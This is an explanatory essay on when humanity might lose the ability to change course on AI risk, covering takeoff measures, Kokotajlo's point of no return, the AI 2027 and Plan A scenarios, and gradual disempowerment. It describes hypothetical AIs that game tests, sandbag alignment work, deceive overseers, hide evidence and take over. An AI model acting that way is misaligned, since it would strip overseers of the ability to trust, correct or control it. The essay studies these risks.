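# The AI point of no return: dating the danger by when people lose the ability to change course

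## Takeoff, world output and the claim that there is only one try

A point of no return is the time after which a given group can do little to change where events lead, even if the bad outcome has not happened yet. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when such a point might come and what would cause it. The idea is easiest to understand in a case where the dates can be calculated from physics.

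Anyone who wants to stop an asteroid from hitting Earth must act long before the day of impact. Ramming an asteroid with a spacecraft changes its speed only slightly, but this makes it a little early or late on each orbit, and the difference adds up over the years. The astronomer Andy Rivkin told Undark (2024) that a deflection has to shift the time of arrival by at least seven minutes, which is roughly how long Earth takes to travel its own width. In 2022 NASA tested this method by crashing its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos. Rivkin estimates that the slowdown from that impact would take 67 years to add up to seven minutes.

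The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how early the deadline can fall. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and estimated that it was about 60 metres across. They soon ruled out a collision with Earth in 2032, but not one with the Moon on 22 December of that year. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) calculated how hard a push would be needed to prevent a lunar impact. On the least favourable assumption about where the asteroid would strike, a push of 0.22 centimetres per second would be enough in November 2028, when it passes closest to the Sun. Fifty days before impact, it would take 310 centimetres per second, about 1,400 times as much. Pushing too hard may also shatter an asteroid into pieces that nobody can steer. For an asteroid of middling mass, the necessary push would exceed the safe limit from early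 March 2029, more than three and a half years before the collision.

That date would move to July 2031 on a more favourable assumption about where the asteroid would strike. It also depends on the method. Barbee and colleagues judged in August 2025 that deflection already looked impractical, but found that a spacecraft launched as late as April 2032 could still break the asteroid into small fragments. NASA (2026) announced that observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 had eliminated the chance of an impact, so nobody had to choose. If the telescope had missed the asteroid, officials would have had to decide whether to send a scouting spacecraft in 2028 with the odds of a collision still at about 4%.

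The philosopher Toby Ord made the general point in *#72* (2020), by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast about his book *The Precipice*. His estimate of the chance that humanity loses its long-term potential this century includes cases in which the damage still lies ahead but nobody can prevent it any more. He advised listeners to "focus on the time of action", when people can still do something, rather than the time of the event. For an asteroid, that means the last date on which people could launch a deflection programme or begin to store enough food. Ord also defines an existential catastrophe as happening when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anybody dies.

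### Alignment and takeover

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. It is hard because developers do not write a modern system's aims into it line by line. They train the system by rewarding some outputs over others and judge the result by its behavior. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it when its programs pass a set of tests. The AI might learn to write good software, or it might learn to pass the tests by any means that works, including tricks that leave the software broken. Both kinds of system behave alike as long as writing good software is the easiest way to pass, so the company may not find out which one it has until circumstances change.

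With a weak system, such a mistake results in a broken program. The larger worry is systems that can plan, persuade and act in the world better than people can. If their aims conflict with human aims, they might gain by removing people's ability to interfere. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), describes the obvious meaning of AI takeover as an AI or group of AIs "firmly in political control of the world", with a monopoly on violence and humans under its orders. People would notice a takeover in this sense, at least once it was complete.

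In 2020 Ord put the chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century at about 50%. If they did, he saw an 80% chance that humanity would survive and remain in charge of its future. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives his 10% estimate for a catastrophe from AI. Ord presented these numbers as his own judgement and did not claim that the evidence compelled them. The catastrophe he was estimating was humanity's loss of control over its future, which could happen without AI killing everyone.

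### Takeoff and world output

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to transformative. AI Impacts, a research group, describes it as AI's passage from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". People call a takeoff slow or fast depending on how long it lasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom counted decades or centuries as slow, months or years as moderate, and minutes to days as fast. These categories don't specify what marks the start or end of a takeoff, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria are generally ambiguous.

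In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measure that is easier to check, based on gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes with no earlier four-year doubling. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, disputes the value of this measure but acknowledges that many people have adopted it.

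If output grows at a steady yearly rate g and doubles in T years, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1. Output that doubles in four years is therefore growing about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year is growing 100% a year.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| About 23 years | 3% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| About 2.6 years | 30% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row roughly matches the world economy today. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026*, projected growth of 3.1% for 2026, and in July it trimmed the forecast to 3.0%, as Quartz (2026) reported. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* says that AI-driven demand is helping the economies of countries in the global technology supply chain, while war is hurting energy importers. The 30% row corresponds to another common milestone, transformative AI,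 which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks of as software that would multiply the world economy's growth rate by ten if people used it wherever it was profitable.

"Slow" is therefore relative. In the middle of Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy would be growing about six times as fast as it does now, and faster than any large country has sustained for long. If it grew by 10, 15, 22 and 33% in successive years, output would double in four years, and the takeoff would count as slow if growth then kept rising until output doubled within one year. A jump from 3% growth straight to 300% would be a fast takeoff. The difference is whether there are several years in which AI is plainly remaking the economy but has not yet finished doing so.

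History gives some support for expecting a slow takeoff. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since. A fast takeoff would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years, including through the industrial revolution. However, estimates of prehistoric output are rough, and the pattern is a useful guide only to the extent that AI resembles earlier technologies.

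World output also measures the effects of AI rather than its abilities. A laboratory could have a very capable system that barely affected growth because few businesses had begun to use it.

### The no-retries premise

Engineers mostly make new technologies safe by watching them fail, working out why, and building a better version. The no-retries premise is that this method eventually stops working for AI, because nobody could try again after a fatal alignment failure. Alignment would therefore have to succeed on the first critical try, which is the first occasion when a failure would be unrecoverable.

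Before the first critical try, developers can still train any number of weaker systems, catch them misbehaving and correct them. It is also hard to dispute that people cannot recover from an unrecoverable failure. The disagreement is over how much developers can learn from the earlier attempts. If a method that worked on weak systems is likely to fail on the first system strong enough to be dangerous, then practice gives false comfort and the critical try is in effect a first attempt. If the method still works on that system, the first critical try may be much like the many tries before it, and not especially frightening.

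On the usual account, a failure becomes unrecoverable when an AI, or a set of AIs, gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. An AI could hold this advantage for some time without using it, and nothing need look wrong during that time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the premise that there is only one try, places the decisive moment at the first AI able to overpower humanity.

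People who expect gradual progress often think that it weakens the premise, mostly because of what happens before AI becomes dangerous. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it does already, so the people who already worry about it end up doing most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many aspects of the problem appear first in systems too weak to cause an existential catastrophe. For example, the developers of the AI that cheats on its software tests can study the cheating, try several remedies and see which still work on the next, somewhat stronger model. If each model is only a little more capable than the one before, the first dangerous model should resemble one that people have already examined.

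Gradual progress may also change who is paying attention. Kokotajlo's list of things that matter about takeoff speed includes warning shots, which are smaller failures people can learn from before a catastrophic one, and how widely people have become concerned about the risk. A government that would ignore a theoretical argument might respond to an accident, and a company embarrassed by its product has a commercial reason to pay for a repair. The list also includes whether progress is spread across many projects. If it is, any single AI will probably face rivals of similar strength, which makes it harder for it to gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

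*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also argues that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so it can make sense for takeoff to start sooner if it then lasts longer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) This is plausible for research, since researchers during takeoff can experiment on systems close to the ones they fear, while earlier researchers have to guess what such systems will be like.

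Even on these arguments, there is still a first critical try, but people would know more about what to expect when they make it. How much more depends on the length of the takeoff. The shift from world output doubling in four years to doubling in one could take only a few years, which is little time for a legislature to pass a law or for rival states to negotiate a treaty.

They also assume that people will still be able to act on the evidence when it arrives, which the asteroid example puts in doubt. Observers learn more about an asteroid's path as it approaches, but the push needed to divert it also grows. A warning in the last two months would be the most accurate, but it would come too late to deflect the asteroid. Gradual progress in AI would likewise supply steadily better evidence about alignment, but a slow takeoff does not guarantee that the people who receive it will still have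 the time and power to act on it. Companies and governments might by then depend on the systems in question, or the people who wanted to change course might have lost the means to persuade anyone else. Kokotajlo proposes dating AI takeover by the loss of influence because people might lose the ability to correct course before world output speeds up, and before any AI is strong enough to overpower them.

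## Kokotajlo's proposal to date takeover by the loss of influence

Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 post to help people plan their careers. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI may have to choose between work that has results soon and work that takes ten years to produce them, such as rising through a government department. If AI takeover is near, the slow option looks bad because its benefits would come too late. Kokotajlo accepts this reasoning but thinks people apply it to the wrong date. Suppose AIs will gain political control of the world in 2045, but nobody will be able to prevent it after 2035. A plan that produces results in 2040 would be five years too late to prevent the takeover, even though AIs would not yet be in control.

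Kokotajlo describes the idea as "obvious but underappreciated", and says he wrote the post because he kept having to explain it. Planners need the date of the point of no return, which he thinks might fall years before the usual milestones, such as world output doubling in four years or somebody deploying a superhuman AGI.

### How much influence people would have to lose

Kokotajlo describes the point of no return in three ways, which can give different dates. The post first describes it as the day when people who work on AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Near the end, the post describes it as the date when it is "too late for us to change the direction things are going" and then, in the same sentence, as the date when "we have significantly less influence over the course of the future" than before.

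A group's influence is how much it can change the probability of an outcome with the actions open to it. Suppose a group could once cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 30% to 20% by doing everything right, but some years later could only cut it from 30% to 26%. The group has lost 60% of its influence. If the point of no return comes when a group has significantly less influence than it used to, that point has passed. But the point has not arrived by the definition at the top of the post, because cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by four percentage points is still significant, and probably worth more than anything else the group could do with its time. That definition is safer for choosing a career, since the comparison with the past could lead people to give up while they could still do a lot of good.

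The answer also depends on who "we" are. The post begins with people who work on AI risk, whom Kokotajlo elsewhere calls "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". They could lose all their influence while a president or a company's board could still stop a dangerous project. Focusing on this group makes sense for career advice, because the readers belong to it, but not for deciding whether humanity as a whole has run out of options.

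Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose influence over several years, and that the loss might have begun already. In that case a planner has no single deadline but loses more the longer they wait, and a slow career plan loses some of its value each year rather than all of it at once.

### Three ways it could be too late

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a developer has a superhuman AI agent but keeps it in a box, where it cannot act on the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build their own version, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. They will release an unaligned AI, and only the boxed AI, which is no safer, will be strong enough to oppose it. Conquering the world might still take years, but Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to prevent, even though humans still hold every public office and the boxed AI has not done anything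 yet.

Another example involves only weak, narrow AIs that have spread through the economy and begun to speed it up. They are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. A government could in principle slow this down or keep AIs out of positions of power, but AI is making so much money that people no longer have the political power to overcome opposition to these measures. They wish they had built a movement earlier, when fewer interests opposed it.

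In the remaining example, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and the factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools. They use them until public debate becomes so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo describes this as the destruction of "collective epistemology", a society's shared ability to work out what is true. He adds that the community of people who worry about AI might also fall apart or get worse at finding good plans. In either case, people can no longer recognise the problem together, so they are unlikely to use whatever other powers they have.

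Only the boxed AI has to be superhuman. In the other two examples, people with ordinary motives close off the options, and no AI seizes anything. This is the most original part of the post, because it means that a dangerously capable system could be the wrong thing to watch for.

However, it's less clear that these losses would be permanent. An accident could break the opposition to a slowdown within weeks, and societies have recovered from periods of bitter factional politics. Profits and propaganda could reduce the influence of people who worry about AI, but the point of no return has passed only if nothing later restores it. Kokotajlo assumes in the examples that the losses are permanent and doesn't argue for it. The boxed AI example leaves less room for recovery, although even there a government able to shut down the rival projects by force could buy more time.

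### Measuring takeoff by the chance to correct course

If the point of no return matters most, a measure of takeoff should describe the years before it. Kokotajlo defines the "crucial period" as the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return caused by AI. He proposes replacing Christiano's test, which is based on how quickly world output doubles, with a list of five conditions. The more fully these conditions hold during the crucial period, the slower the takeoff.

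Two of the conditions are warning shots and widespread awareness of the risk, and people can become aware without warning shots. In one of Kokotajlo's stories, much of the alarm comes from seeing how profitable weaker AIs have become and how fast research is moving. That alarm might be enough to get a law passed, but engineers would learn much less from it about what to fix than they would from a real failure.

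Kokotajlo also asks whether the important AIs differ from one another or are all lightly retrained copies of the same model. Copies would probably share the original's flaws, so they might all fail together, and using one to check another would be poor protection. If the systems vary, people may still be able to trust the others when one fails, but a repair for one might not work on the rest.

Another condition is that progress is spread across many projects. Rivals may keep any one AI from overpowering the rest, but anyone who wants to slow down then has more people to persuade. In the example of the boxed AI, the rivals make the situation hopeless. If only one project could build such a system, its leaders could leave it in the box as long as they liked.

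Finally, Kokotajlo includes "craziness", meaning a world where many important things are happening fast and new technologies have changed the strategic situation. He doesn't say that this would help, and it could easily do harm. Upheaval might make governments willing to consider measures they would have dismissed a year earlier. But it would also leave officials with less attention for any one problem, and plans written for a calmer world would become useless.

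The list therefore describes a situation more than it measures the chance of correction, and counting how many conditions hold would not show whether people could still change course. Kokotajlo sees some value in this looseness because it encourages people to ask whether some conditions might arise without the others.

Kokotajlo tells a story to show how far his definition can differ from Christiano's. A government joins with a leading technology company, takes over the country's major computing centres and scales up existing designs until it has a human-level AGI. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it barely affects the economy. But it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. World output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Kokotajlo calls it fast because the decisive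 system came abruptly from a single concentrated effort. He also describes the reverse, in which years of profitable AI and many warning shots come before the dangerous system, while world output grows at 3% until growth jumps to 300%.

An obvious objection is that craziness, unlike world output, can't be looked up. Kokotajlo concedes that his definition lacks precise criteria, but he would rather sharpen a definition that captures what matters than keep a precise one that doesn't. He suggests that the market value of the leading AI projects would already be a better proxy than world output. A more awkward problem is that the definition depends on the years before the point of no return, so people can't say how fast the takeoff is without some idea of when that point will come.

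### The deciding vote in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, where part of his job was to forecast the future of AI. He resigned in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the following few years. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that each step in the story was their best guess at what was most likely to follow the one before.

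In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AIs to automate AI research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at this research than any human. Agent-4's training rewarded claims that looked honest, whether or not they were, and it has ended up with aims the company did not intend. It plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. An older model, Agent-3, then finds that adding noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as though they had been doing it badly on purpose. Tools for reading Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. This is evidence of sabotage but not proof, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

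| Date in the story | What happens | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Safety researchers circulate a memo about Agent-4 | Stop using it and go back to Agent-3 |
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it | Reverse the decision, if new evidence convinces the committee |
| December 2027 | Agent-5, built by Agent-4, advises senior officials | Probably shut it down, if they try |
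| 2028 | Agent-5 enters the armed forces and transforms the economy | Approve decisions that it has in practice already made |
| 2029 | People realise that the AIs could overpower them | Very little |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone | Nothing |

According to the scenario, December 2027 was "probably the last month" in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, about two and a half years before the open takeover. The safety researchers lose their influence earlier, in October, when the vote leaves them able only to hope that the company's quick fixes work. So the story has one date for the people who work on AI risk and a later one for humanity, and the "we" in the 2020 post could mean either group.

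In December people could probably still shut the AI down. In the scenario, this makes an open coup risky for Agent-5, so it works through the existing political system. It gives officials excellent advice that also increases their reliance on it, and it keeps evidence against it from reaching the committee. People can therefore still physically stop the AI for some time after they have lost any realistic prospect of deciding to do so.

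*AI 2027* gives less support to the idea that this could happen before AI looks very powerful or the economy speeds up. Agent-4 is superhuman at AI research before the vote, and economic output is already "ballooning" by December. Of Kokotajlo's three early examples, the story is most like the boxed AI, because both involve a competitor close behind and no time to work out what is wrong.

AI 2027 also has an ending in which the company slows down and solves alignment at the last minute. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in September 2025 that this was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. It depends on researchers catching Agent-4, and a note in the scenario describes it as very plausible that they would not. If they didn't, there would be no memo and no vote, and the point of no return would pass without anyone facing a decision. Kokotajlo wanted governments to act much earlier, for example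 by developing ways to check what other countries' AI chips are doing. He also wanted companies to reveal more about their research, because if one of them fully automated it, the public might not find out for six months.

The scenario is a story, so it can't show that events would go this way, and Kokotajlo has since moved his dates back. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he puts the chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He told the senators that people are now like managers with AI employees, but after that automation they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs. They would depend on the AIs' own explanations to understand what was going on. They could still give orders, but they would have trouble knowing which ones to give.

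### Keeping the choice open until 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled *Plan A* and published in July, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. According to the summary in Axios' *First look* (2026), the argument is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

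Kokotajlo set out the plan's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Governments should buy time by forbidding companies to let AIs rapidly improve themselves. Companies should publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders. And if the agreement breaks down, the world should be able to return to roughly where it was before. The first three would create several of the conditions on his 2020 list, since open research makes failures easier to see, and letting others catch up spreads progress across more projects.

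Reversibility is new, and it deals with a danger that the delay itself would create. Companies would keep building data centres during the agreement, so if it collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go faster than if nobody had paused. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the plan's answer, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

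This would take away the extra chips but not what researchers had learned during the pause, which the companies would have published by then. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) argues that how much harm failure would do depends on how dangerous the world would have been without a deal. If an uncontrolled race were 99% likely to end in extinction, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented any explosive improvement in AI, the stockpiled chips could cause the explosion that the plan is meant to prevent and bring the point of no return closer.

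The plan halts AI progress in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and sets huge numbers of them to work on alignment. If they don't solve it, the pause can in principle continue indefinitely. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that waiting too long is also dangerous because arms treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. By the plan's estimates, inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and a country secretly using the missing 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The time available for changing course is therefore longer than in *AI 2027*, but still limited.

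Plan A also ends with people deliberately giving up some control. Once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, which the plan supposes might be around 2040, they hand over certain final powers. Alexander's example is an AI in charge of nuclear missiles that refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Human leaders, including the American president and China's ruler, would still make everyday policy, but they might not be able to take those powers back. Plan A therefore postpones the point of no return until people have good reason to think they won't need to change course.

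That certainty is the weak spot. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer had to, so the failure would become obvious only when it was too late. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and its authors think the chance that they will adopt it or something like it is only 5–20%. He also told Lawfare that he might have been wrong to write a story in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States would be more likely to get an agreement if it regulated its own companies first.

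Plan A also separates the point of no return from economic growth, though here rapid growth can come first, the reverse of what Kokotajlo emphasised in 2020. World output could double every year in the 2030s while people still had the power to stop. But they would have much less economic power. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and the rest would live on a dividend paid by the state. Kokotajlo worries that people who lose their jobs to AI will also lose political power, because a government has less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

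## The view that influence drains away without any sudden jump

Kokotajlo's worry about citizens their government no longer needs doesn't depend on any AI wanting power. Some researchers think this kind of change could bring about a point of no return by itself. They think people could lose their influence through a long series of ordinary decisions to give AI a job that a person used to do. Most of those decisions would make sense to whoever made them, and none would look like the moment when humanity lost control.

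### Steering by what people can measure

Paul Christiano, who proposed measuring takeoff by how fast world output doubles, gave an early version of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether he has reached the right answer. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

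Institutions already have this problem. A city might judge its police by the number of complaints and how safe residents say they feel. These figures are useful as long as preventing crime is the easiest way to improve them. A powerful AI assigned to improve them might find it easier to hide police failures, discourage complaints and give residents a false sense of security. Christiano imagines something similar for investors. Their shares gain value every year, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect.

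Christiano thinks that for a while people would notice such tricks and limit them by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. But as the system became more complex, finding and fixing its faults would become too hard for human reasoning. People would have to give that job to AI too and judge its repairs by something they could measure, so the process for correcting mistakes would have the same flaw as the systems it was correcting.

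Perhaps nobody would ever raise the alarm. Christiano doubts there would be a definite moment when most people agreed that the world had "gone off the rails". People would really be getting richer for a time, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano is describing what happens if developers fail to make AIs that try to do what their users intend. If they succeed, Bob can get honest advice from an AI, and people might see through misleading statistics more easily than they do today. So the strength of his argument depends on how good the case is for expecting that failure.

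### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to avoid that assumption. They think people could lose control of their civilisation even if each AI did what its operator asked. Their argument has six claims.

The first is that large social systems, such as economies and governments, mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees it. Kulveit and colleagues call this alignment too, so an economy can be aligned or misaligned, as an AI can. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas act mainly out of self-interest but get coffee to anyone who can pay, and most people can pay because they do work that somebody else wants done. They don't say that the results are fair, and they acknowledge that such systems have sometimes produced horrors.

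The second claim, on which the rest depends, is that people keep these systems aligned through explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is what people do on purpose, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit control exists because institutions can't function without people. A government needs workers to tax, clerks to run its offices and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator who never holds an election needs enough of these people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it.

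Their third claim is that both kinds of control weaken if institutions rely less on human work. This is obvious for implicit control, but much explicit control also depends on human work. A strike is a deliberate act, but it threatens an employer only if AI can't replace the strikers. Elections might continue with their usual formalities while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

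The fourth claim is that social systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Christiano's police force would be one example. Another is social media, where companies already test and adjust content in ways that make it more addictive. The fifth claim is that trouble in one system spreads to others, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. The sixth is that if the economy, culture and states drift away from human interests together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and at the extreme might be unable to keep themselves alive.

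These claims describe what would follow if institutions stopped relying on people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will lead institutions to do so. A company that insists on human review of every important decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. It takes years to train a human expert, whereas anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI. Employers and students who think AI may soon take over a skill also have less reason to invest in it, which makes it more likely that AI will take it over. Governments face the same pressure from other governments, especially in military matters.

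### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxation shows how the loss of influence might spread from one system to another. Suppose 80% of a government's revenue depends on wages, and a general strike cuts wages in half. The government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. Now suppose AI companies have taken over most of the work, so that 90% of revenue comes from their profits and 10% from wages. If the profits hold up, the same strike costs the government 5% of its revenue. The government also has less to gain from good schools, because its revenue no longer depends much on what educated workers produce.

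The state could support people without wages by taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds. That would deal with poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the state economic leverage over citizens who depended on it for their income. The companies paying the taxes would have leverage over the state. They could use their money, and AI systems that produced much of what people read and watched, to persuade the public that further automation was in everyone's interest. A politician who wanted to slow automation would then have fewer voters to rely on and more tax revenue to lose. If automation went further, the state would depend even more on AI profits, and all these pressures would grow.

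The closest existing parallel is a state that lives on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on such "rentier states", which can use their wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army while needing little from everyone else. Norway fits their argument poorly, because it has remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth. But Norway was democratic before it found oil, and its other industries and public services still need workers, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a country that needed hardly any.

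David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects people who lose their jobs to turn to political activism. He thinks that if 30 or 40% of the population had time to block roads all day, a state that allowed as much protest as it does now would collapse, so governments would restrict protest. They would also have one less reason to let people move about freely, since those people would no longer have to get to work.

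Duvenaud doesn't expect any particular party to seize power. He thinks candidates would win elections by promising to keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries would stop them from keeping the promise. Voters would be angry every time and still have no way to get the policy they wanted.

### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they lose basic freedoms or struggle to meet their basic needs.

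People could become much richer while losing most of their influence over the economy. They now receive nearly all of the world's income, as workers, owners or recipients of benefits. If the economy grew a thousandfold and their share fell to 1%, they would be about ten times as rich as before, but the other 99% of the economy would serve purposes they might not choose or even understand. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states that govern them.

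Relative disempowerment would be hard to recognise as a disaster, since prices and crime might fall and public services improve. But the point of no return would probably come during this comfortable period, because that is when people would lose the power to object to what came next. Kulveit and colleagues would count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if nothing worse followed, since humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. That fits Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which doesn't require anybody to die.

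Absolute disempowerment needs a further step. Duvenaud describes people living in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows around them, until land, energy or some other basic resource runs short. The land and energy that keep one small community comfortable could then support millions of artificial minds, and others might come to see the community as selfish for holding on to them. Wiblin asked why people wouldn't be safe if they owned all the AIs and collected the profits. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly failed to share in the wealth it created.

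As Duvenaud understands it, though, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep a small share of the income forever. In a vast economy, even a small share could pay for a very good life. The case for relative disempowerment is therefore a good deal stronger than the case for destitution or extinction.

Duvenaud himself thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely get only partway before an alignment failure or a much faster takeover happens. In that case, the gradual loss of influence would matter mainly because it left people in a weaker position when the failure or takeover came.

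### Whether the loss would be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible". People who wanted it back could no longer threaten to withhold their work, taxes or military service. An automated security service might predict unrest and stop it before it pressured the government. If the law and the economy had become too complex for people to follow, they would need AI to tell them what had gone wrong and what to change.

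Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to make up for another's failure shifts the burden onto an institution that is itself coming to depend less on people. The state can redistribute income if people lose their wages, public opinion can force the state to respond if it ignores citizens, and the state can regulate the media if AI is distorting public opinion. But regulating culture gives the state power over how citizens understand the world, just when they are losing influence over the state. Giving voters more power leaves the state more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

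This is a good reason to distrust any remedy that relies on another institution staying healthy, but it doesn't show that every remedy would fail. The three systems may weaken at different speeds, and a government could act while it still depends on its voters. For example, it could give every citizen shares in AI companies and make those shares hard for later governments to take away. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but critics who expect society to resist are more hopeful that it will.

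The six claims would establish that people lose influence, but the loss is permanent only if something prevents recovery. A government whose citizens had little influence over it might still be able to close data centres or order companies to employ people again. To show permanence, the argument must also assume that reversing course alone would be too damaging for anyone with the power to do it, and that those with the power couldn't agree to do it together.

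Kulveit and colleagues come close to stating this premise when they discuss remedies. Limits on AI usually mean giving up some wealth, so companies have a reason to evade them, and that reason grows with the wealth at stake. A country that accepts limits may also fall behind one that doesn't. They conclude that success will depend on international coordination. Their premise is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics, and governments have sometimes reached such agreements. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder because a country could gain far more by cheating.

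Coordination would still be a problem even if engineers solved an important part of alignment. Suppose every AI switches off when its owner tells it to and never tries to prevent this. To undo a mistake, somebody would still have to give the order. If hospitals, power grids and food distribution ran on AI, and few people remembered how to manage without it, switching it off could kill many people. A company that switched off its own AIs would also lose its customers to one that didn't.

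Two rival states with AI-run economies could face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to switch off their AIs. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), each state scores 3 if both switch off and 1 if both carry on. If only one switches off, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Each state does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 although both would prefer 3. A treaty with inspections and penalties could change the scores, and while such a treaty remained possible, the loss of influence wouldn't be permanent. People could therefore live in a heavily automated world for a long time without having passed the point of no return.

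But the off switches might not last. Owners might remove them for fear that hackers would use them. Legislators might give AIs a legal right not to be switched off, with support from voters who had grown attached to AI companions. Each of these decisions would leave fewer people able to carry out an agreement if states reached one.

### Workers' share of income

If institutions are coming to need people less, labour's share of national income should eventually fall. Kulveit and colleagues write that the share of US gross domestic product (GDP) that pays for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. They take this as a sign that the economy is still mostly a system of people producing things for other people. But according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employees' wages and benefits were only 49.6%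 of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

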